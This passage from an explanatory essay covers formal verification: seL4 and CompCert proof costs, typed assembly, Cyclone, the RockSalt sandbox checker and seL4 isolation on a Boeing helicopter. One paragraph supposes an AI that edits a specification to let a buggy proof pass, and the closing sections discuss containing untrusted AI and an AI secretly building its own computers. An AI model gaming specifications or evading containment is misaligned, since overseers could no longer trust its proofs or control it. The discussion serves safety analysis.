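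The figure of 1,100 person-years is only an illustration, because it assumes that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a system's specification, which Klein and colleagues acknowledge nobody has shown. In most of the projects they studied, the quadratic relationship was much weaker unless they left out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. When other researchers examined about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, the relationship held well in only about 50, though software proofs were among the best fits. The evidence gives reason to doubt that a system ten times larger would cost only ten times as much, but it is too weak to estimate the actual cost.

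### How the cost can fall

Once a team has proved functional correctness, further proofs can take much less effort. Klein told Muehlhauser that proving integrity on seL4's abstract specification took a twentieth of the effort of the original code verification. In the detailed records, integrity took 7.4 person-months, about an eighteenth of the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4.

However, this compares the effort of proving two different theorems. Klein et al. estimated that proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long as proving it on the specification, so ten is a better measure of the effort the abstraction saved. The saving for confidentiality was smaller, a factor of about six. That proof took 40.7 person-months, against an estimate of at least 20 person-years for a direct proof. Nearly half of the time went into removing choices that the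 specification had left open, since an implementation could leak information through them, and into repairing the earlier proofs. A team gets these savings only if it has already proved functional correctness.

Muehlhauser also asked Klein whether anyone was likely to verify a program as complex as seL4 if its developers hadn't designed it for proof. Klein thought it unlikely in 2014, but said this could change in five to ten years as techniques improved and the effort fell. In their paper from the same year, he and his co-authors were optimistic that automation would soon halve the cost of verification, which they thought would make verified software of seL4's size competitive with ordinary software.

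Three years later, Klein and colleagues still described verification as expensive and hard to scale. More recently, Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes verified systems as still rare and expensive. Galois sells verification and is arguing for more investment in it, so it has an interest in describing the problem as unsolved. Neither source settles whether someone could now verify a large program that wasn't designed for proof. But verification costs in general seem to have fallen more slowly than Klein hoped.

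### Proofs written by AI

In 2017 Klein and colleagues wrote that automated methods were not yet powerful enough to find deep, large proofs by themselves. Galois now claims that "AI makes proof abundant", but gives no task, success rate, price or account of how much people helped. We therefore can't tell from this claim how much cheaper a proof like seL4's has become.

The seL4 figures suggest an upper limit on how much AI could save. If AI had built all the proof tools and found all the proofs for free, it would have removed 20 of the 22.7 person-years and left 2.7, less than the 4 estimated for an unverified kernel. The real saving would be smaller, because AI costs money to run and some of those 20 person-years went into working out what the kernel should do.

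Writing proofs is a good task for AI because the proof assistant will catch its mistakes. Proof scripts made up 44% of the lines in CompCert's 2009 back end, and the statements of lemmas and theorems, with their supporting definitions, made up another 21%. AI could safely write most of these lines, since most lemmas are only steps towards the final theorem.

Another 10% consisted of specifications, mainly definitions of what programs in each language mean. People still have to check the specifications the final theorem relies on, because a proof can succeed despite errors in them, as happened with CompCert's processor descriptions. Galois also points out that the field has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C, a problem the seL4 team ran into when it considered relying on CompCert.

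It would also be hard to finish the specification first and leave everything else to AI. The first draft of seL4's abstract specification took only about four person-months, but the proof connecting it to the executable specification led to some 300 changes in the abstract one. When a proof fails, either the program or the specification may be wrong, and someone has to decide which.

While verifying the C code, the seL4 team made 34 changes to the specifications to record restrictions in the code, such as a maximum size for address space identifiers. That was reasonable, because users can work within a limit they know about. But an AI that could edit the specification, and whose only goal was to complete the proof, could make the same kind of change to allow a bug, and the proof assistant would accept the result.

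## What can be done for software too large to prove?

Most software is too large, or changes too often, for anyone to prove that it does everything its specification says. Programmers can get weaker guarantees with much less work, and much of Morrisett's research was about how to provide them.

### Types for machine code

A type checker examines programs before they run and rejects any that might treat data as the wrong kind of thing, for instance by using a number as a memory address. A web browser could check a Java program this way, but only in a form that the processor couldn't execute directly. A compiler then translated the program into machine instructions, and a bug in that compiler could open a security hole after the check. In *TALx86*, Morrisett, Crary and colleagues moved the check to the machine instructions themselves.

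Their typed assembly language is ordinary code for Intel's 32-bit x86 processors with added annotations. The most important annotations are on labels, the places in the code that a program can jump to. Each of these annotations lists the kinds of value that particular registers must hold before the program may jump there.

One of their examples is a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, with a counter in one register and the running sum in another. The label at the top of its loop requires an integer in both. The checker assumes that a label's requirements hold, then tracks what kind of value each following instruction leaves in each register. It allows adding 1 to an integer but rejects adding 1 to a pointer. At every jump, it confirms that the registers meet the requirements of the destination, so it never has to work out how many times the loop will run.

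The function ends by copying the sum into the counter's register, where the caller expects an integer. If a faulty compiler left out this copy, the function would return the counter's final value, 0, instead of the sum. The checker would still accept the program, because 0 is also an integer.

The safety of the code no longer depends on the compiler, since unsafe output would fail the check. But the compiler has to produce the annotations, and programmers have to write in a language safe enough for it to do so. The team's own language, Popcorn, resembled C but had no pointer arithmetic or casts (instructions to treat one type of data as another). The garbage collector and a small run-time library still had to be trusted. The team had proved its type system sound only for a simpler, idealised assembly language.

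### Cyclone

Popcorn was little help with existing C code, so Morrisett's next language stayed much closer to C. In *Cyclone*, Jim, Morrisett and colleagues (2002) blamed buffer overruns more on C's design than on careless programmers. For example, the standard way to go through an array in C leaves a pointer just past the end, and the program overruns the array if it then uses that pointer.

When the Cyclone compiler can't establish that an operation is safe, it adds a run-time check. If a check wouldn't be enough, it rejects the program. Some of the programs it rejects are safe, because no analysis can perfectly separate safe programs from unsafe ones.

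Programmers help by choosing between kinds of pointer. An ordinary pointer may be null, meaning it points to nothing, so the compiler adds a check before the program uses it. A "never-null" pointer doesn't need that check. Neither kind allows arithmetic, but a "fat" pointer does. A fat pointer takes up more memory because it carries the bounds of its array, which the program has to check. Switching from one kind to another means changing a single character in a declaration.

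Cyclone also prevents dangling pointers, which point to memory that the program has given up. A C function can write text into a temporary buffer and return a pointer to it, even though the buffer's memory is free for reuse when the function ends. GCC warned about the simplest version of this mistake, but missed it if the function first copied the pointer into another variable. Cyclone tracks which region of memory each pointer leads to, and rejects both versions. It analyses one function at a time so that it can handle large programs, so programmers must sometimes state in a function's declaration which regions its pointers use.

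Morrisett writes in *Type Checking Systems Code* that programmers had to change about 10% of the code when they ported a program from C, mostly to choose kinds of pointer. At that rate, porting the 60 million lines of Windows Vista would have meant changing six million of them.

The slowdown depended on the program. In 2002 a simple web server ran as fast as it did in C, while scientific programs ran three to five times slower. In his 2007 report, Morrisett wrote that small benchmarks ran about 60% slower on average and that one web server came within 2% of its speed in C. By then the compiler could often show that a check was unnecessary, and it removed more than 92% of the null and bounds checks when it compiled itself.

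A Cyclone program can still compute the wrong answer. It can also stop when a check fails, which blocks an attacker who wants to take over the machine but may help one who only wants to crash it.

In *Hardening Legacy C/C++ Code*, Morrisett (2012) compared several ways for a compiler to add protection to C and C++ code that nobody will port. Randomising where a program's parts sit in memory adds essentially no overhead but leaves "gaping holes". Software fault isolation guarantees that a program stays within its own part of memory, with low overhead, but protects less than type safety does. Techniques that come close to type safety can slow some programs badly, and they break more programs than the weaker techniques do. All of these depend on compilers, which can make the trusted base large.

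### Checking what a compiler produces

Nobody has to trust a compiler if something reliable checks its output. The seL4 team took this approach with GCC by proving that one binary matched its C code. In *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett (2011) tried to make such checks routine for LLVM's optimiser, which developers were changing too quickly for anyone to keep a proof up to date.

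Their tool runs the optimiser without looking inside it, then compares each function before and after optimisation. If it can't show that the two versions do the same thing, it keeps the original. A false alarm therefore leaves the program somewhat slower than it could have been, but doesn't introduce an error.

Suppose a function computes 3 + 3, multiplies the result by a, and adds the product to itself. LLVM replaces this with a × 6 shifted left by one binary place, which doubles it. The tool represents both versions in a single graph of how their values depend on one another. It replaces 3 + 3 with 6, after which both versions contain the same a × 6. It then replaces "x + x" with "x shifted left by one", because LLVM tends to use that form. Both results are now the same point in the graph, so the two versions are equivalent.

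With a small set of such rules, the tool validated about 80% of functions in a test on the database SQLite and a set of C programs that included GCC. The tool took roughly three person-months to build. Many failures came from missing rules. For example, LLVM moves the measurement of an unchanging string's length out of a loop, because the result is the same every time. The tool had no rule for this, so it rejected a correct optimisation.

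The 80% measures how much optimisation would survive validation. It doesn't show how many LLVM bugs the tool would catch, because Tristan and colleagues counted every alarm as false. They also hadn't proved the validator correct. It ignored run-time errors and programs that never finish, and it couldn't handle optimisations that span several functions. The three person-months spent on the validator therefore achieved much less than the three person-years spent on the first CompCert.

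### RockSalt

In RockSalt, the checker itself has a proof. RockSalt was designed for Native Client, a Google service that let Chrome run machine code from websites. Before running the code, Chrome had to check that the code would use only its own memory, stay within its own instructions or approved entry points, and make no direct calls to the operating system. Google's checker was about 600 statements of C, and a contest run by Google showed that early versions had bugs attackers could exploit.

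The x86 instruction set makes this check difficult because its instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, possibly a forbidden one. Native Client therefore required every direct jump, whose destination is written into the code, to lead to the start of an instruction. If the program computed the destination instead, the instruction just before the jump had to round the address down to a multiple of 32, and an instruction had to start at every 32nd byte. Google modified GCC to insert the rounding instructions and the padding needed for this alignment.

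In *RockSalt*, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues wrote a replacement checker in about 80 lines of Rocq. It matches each piece of code against three patterns: a harmless instruction that doesn't jump, a direct jump, and a rounding instruction followed by a computed jump. It rejects the program if any piece fits none of them. A final pass checks that the program follows the rules about where instructions start. A program inside Rocq generates the pattern tables from readable descriptions of the instructions, and the team proved that generator correct.

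They proved that if the checker accepts a program, and the browser loads its code and data into separate parts of memory, the program will stay inside its sandbox. The proof uses induction, as CompCert's proofs do. The machine's state counts as safe if the registers that mark the memory boundaries have their original values, the code hasn't changed, and the next instruction starts one of the patterns that the checker matched. From any safe state, the machine reaches another safe state after one instruction, or after two for a rounding instruction and its jump, so a program that starts in a safe state can't escape.

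This theorem doesn't depend on GCC. If Google's modified version failed to round an address, RockSalt would reject the program. For this purpose, proving a small checker is better than proving a whole compiler, because a hostile website doesn't have to use the proved compiler. But a checker can only enforce properties it can recognise in the output. For example, RockSalt accepts a program that calculates taxes incorrectly, as long as the program stays inside the sandbox.

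The checker also ran fast enough for a browser. On an artificial program of about 200,000 lines, it took 0.24 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.90 but supported floating-point and other instructions that RockSalt didn't. The proofs came to 10,000 lines, or 125 for each line of the checker, a higher ratio than seL4's. But many of the proofs concern the x86 processor and could be reused in other projects.

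One gap in the proof was the C version the team expected to use, which they had translated by hand and only tested. It agreed with Google's checker on every one of more than 2,000 small random programs. Another gap was the description of the processor, which they tested against real chips on more than 10 million executed instructions.

Those tests missed an error in the specification that the attempted proof caught. The team couldn't prove that no sequence of bytes stood for two different instructions, because someone had flipped a bit in the description of a rare form of the "move" instruction. Compilers seldom produce that form, so the randomly generated C programs hadn't exercised it. Pierce said proofs tend to expose such mistakes in specifications.

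### Proving the core of SAFE

The SAFE team had hoped to verify its operating system's code as the seL4 team had verified its kernel. Pierce told Muehlhauser that there turned out to be too much code, changing too fast, for a small verification team. According to Hrițcu's slides, the project's primary goal was to design and build a much more secure machine, and verification was secondary.

The team instead proved theorems about simplified models of the most important mechanisms. Pierce considers the most interesting theorem to be the one about the rule store, which decides what each instruction may do with tagged data. The proof starts from an abstract machine that guarantees noninterference, meaning that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs. It then shows that a simplified version of the SAFE hardware, together with the software that fills the rule store, preserves this property. The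 team chose this mechanism because the rest of SAFE's security depends on it and the hardware and software interact in complicated ways.

For larger parts of the system, the team tested the code against its specification on random inputs. These tests need no proof, so they are easier to repeat when the code changes.

Reubenstein, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016) report in *Semantically Aware Foundation Environment (SAFE)* that by the end of the project the team had also verified memory safety and compartmentalisation for the designs of the extra security hardware, and noninterference for part of the Breeze language. They call the operating system "provably secure against whole classes of attacks", such as buffer overflows. That is a reasonable description of the design, but the proofs don't cover the operating system's running code or show that a finished chip would match the verified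 models. The project delivered its processor as a simulation on reprogrammable chips.

Pierce's gut estimate for SAFE was 4, on a scale where a good unverified system scores 1 and a fully verified one scores 8. The estimate assumed a finished, polished version, but in 2014 SAFE was still an incomplete prototype. The scale has no units, so a system that scores 4 wouldn't necessarily suffer twice as many break-ins as one that scores 8. Pierce also said that the proofs, though limited, had been extremely useful in helping the team understand the core design and build it cleanly.

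### Isolating the parts that nobody can prove

A verified kernel can keep the unproved parts of a system away from the parts that matter most. Klein gave Muehlhauser the example of a log file that only one component may write to. In an ordinary system, someone would have to prove either that every other program with file access leaves the log alone, or that the file system's access controls work. Instead, a small filter between those programs and the file system can refuse any request to write to the log. The filter is easy to prove correct, and the kernel ensures that nothing can bypass it.

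*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, describes a much larger example. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the software of an autonomous Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of its mission computer, which handles the camera and communications and sends commands to a separate flight computer.

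They first ran the existing software unchanged, with its Linux operating system, inside a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into isolated parts. They rewrote the parts for communication, encryption and mission management in a type-safe language called Ivory. They left the camera software on Linux and expected it to have vulnerabilities.

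In the next test, the attackers had all the code and documentation, and full control of the camera's virtual machine. They could send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives, but they couldn't get out of the virtual machine. In February 2017 the helicopter flew safely under attack, and the safety pilot on board didn't touch the controls.

The flight is good evidence that isolation contains the kind of attack the team tried, but it doesn't prove that the helicopter is secure. Ivory rules out crashes and memory errors but doesn't guarantee that a program does the right thing, and the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole mission computer was informal. The method is also less useful when a property depends on many components, or on very large ones, because isolation can't show that a component works correctly.

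Klein suggested a way to deal with one such component, the complex program that steers an autonomous vehicle. Engineers add a second controller that is simple enough for them to have high assurance that it works. Normally the complex controller steers while the simple one checks that the vehicle is within safe limits. If a fault or an attack pushes the vehicle outside them, the simple controller takes over and flies it home or lands it in a free spot. This approach requires limits that a simple program can check and a safe action that is still available when the vehicle crosses them. Klein called the approach a good first step that doesn't work for everything.

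### How far this reaches for AI

Even if the complex controller were a neural network, engineers could still specify and verify the kernel beneath it, the filters around it and the controller that replaces it. Specifying what the network itself should do is much harder. Klein pointed out that the designers of a self-driving car don't need to predict every obstacle. The car only has to notice that something is in its way and react better than a human driver would, whether the obstacle is debris or a child. That makes the problem easier, but engineers would have to show that a car drives better than people more by measurement than by proof.

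Klein also argued that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, because nobody knows what it will do. This is too strong for some kinds of safety. RockSalt guarantees that programs its developers have never seen will stay inside their sandbox. But Klein is right about harm a system can do with its legitimate powers. For example, a proof that an AI can send messages only through an approved channel does not show whether the messages are honest.

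Proponents of provable safety rely mostly on guarantees like RockSalt's. Some say they want to prove that the software, cryptography and hardware around AI systems will withstand attack, including attack by AI. They aren't trying to prove that a mind, human or artificial, will always act safely. People can already prove that systems resist attack, but it takes so much labour that they rarely try unless the stakes are high. Proponents expect AI to greatly reduce that labour. An untrusted AI could also supply a design or a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a small trusted checker would verify the proof. People could use proved hardware to limit an AI's computing power and control whether it can copy itself.

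Critics see two problems with going further than this. Someone would have to define safe states of the world precisely enough to prove things about them, and then predict what a very complicated neural network will do in that world. Some critics accept that proved infrastructure would usefully supplement work on giving AI systems the right goals, but they object that an AI with bad goals could act outside that infrastructure, for example by secretly building its own computers and factories.

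Proponents agree that a hidden AI would be a serious danger. One answer is networks of sensors that provably reveal only a specified kind of violation, which might make rival states willing to accept inspection. The more complete answer is to run every AI on a single proved infrastructure, though even its supporters expect the period before it exists to be the most dangerous.
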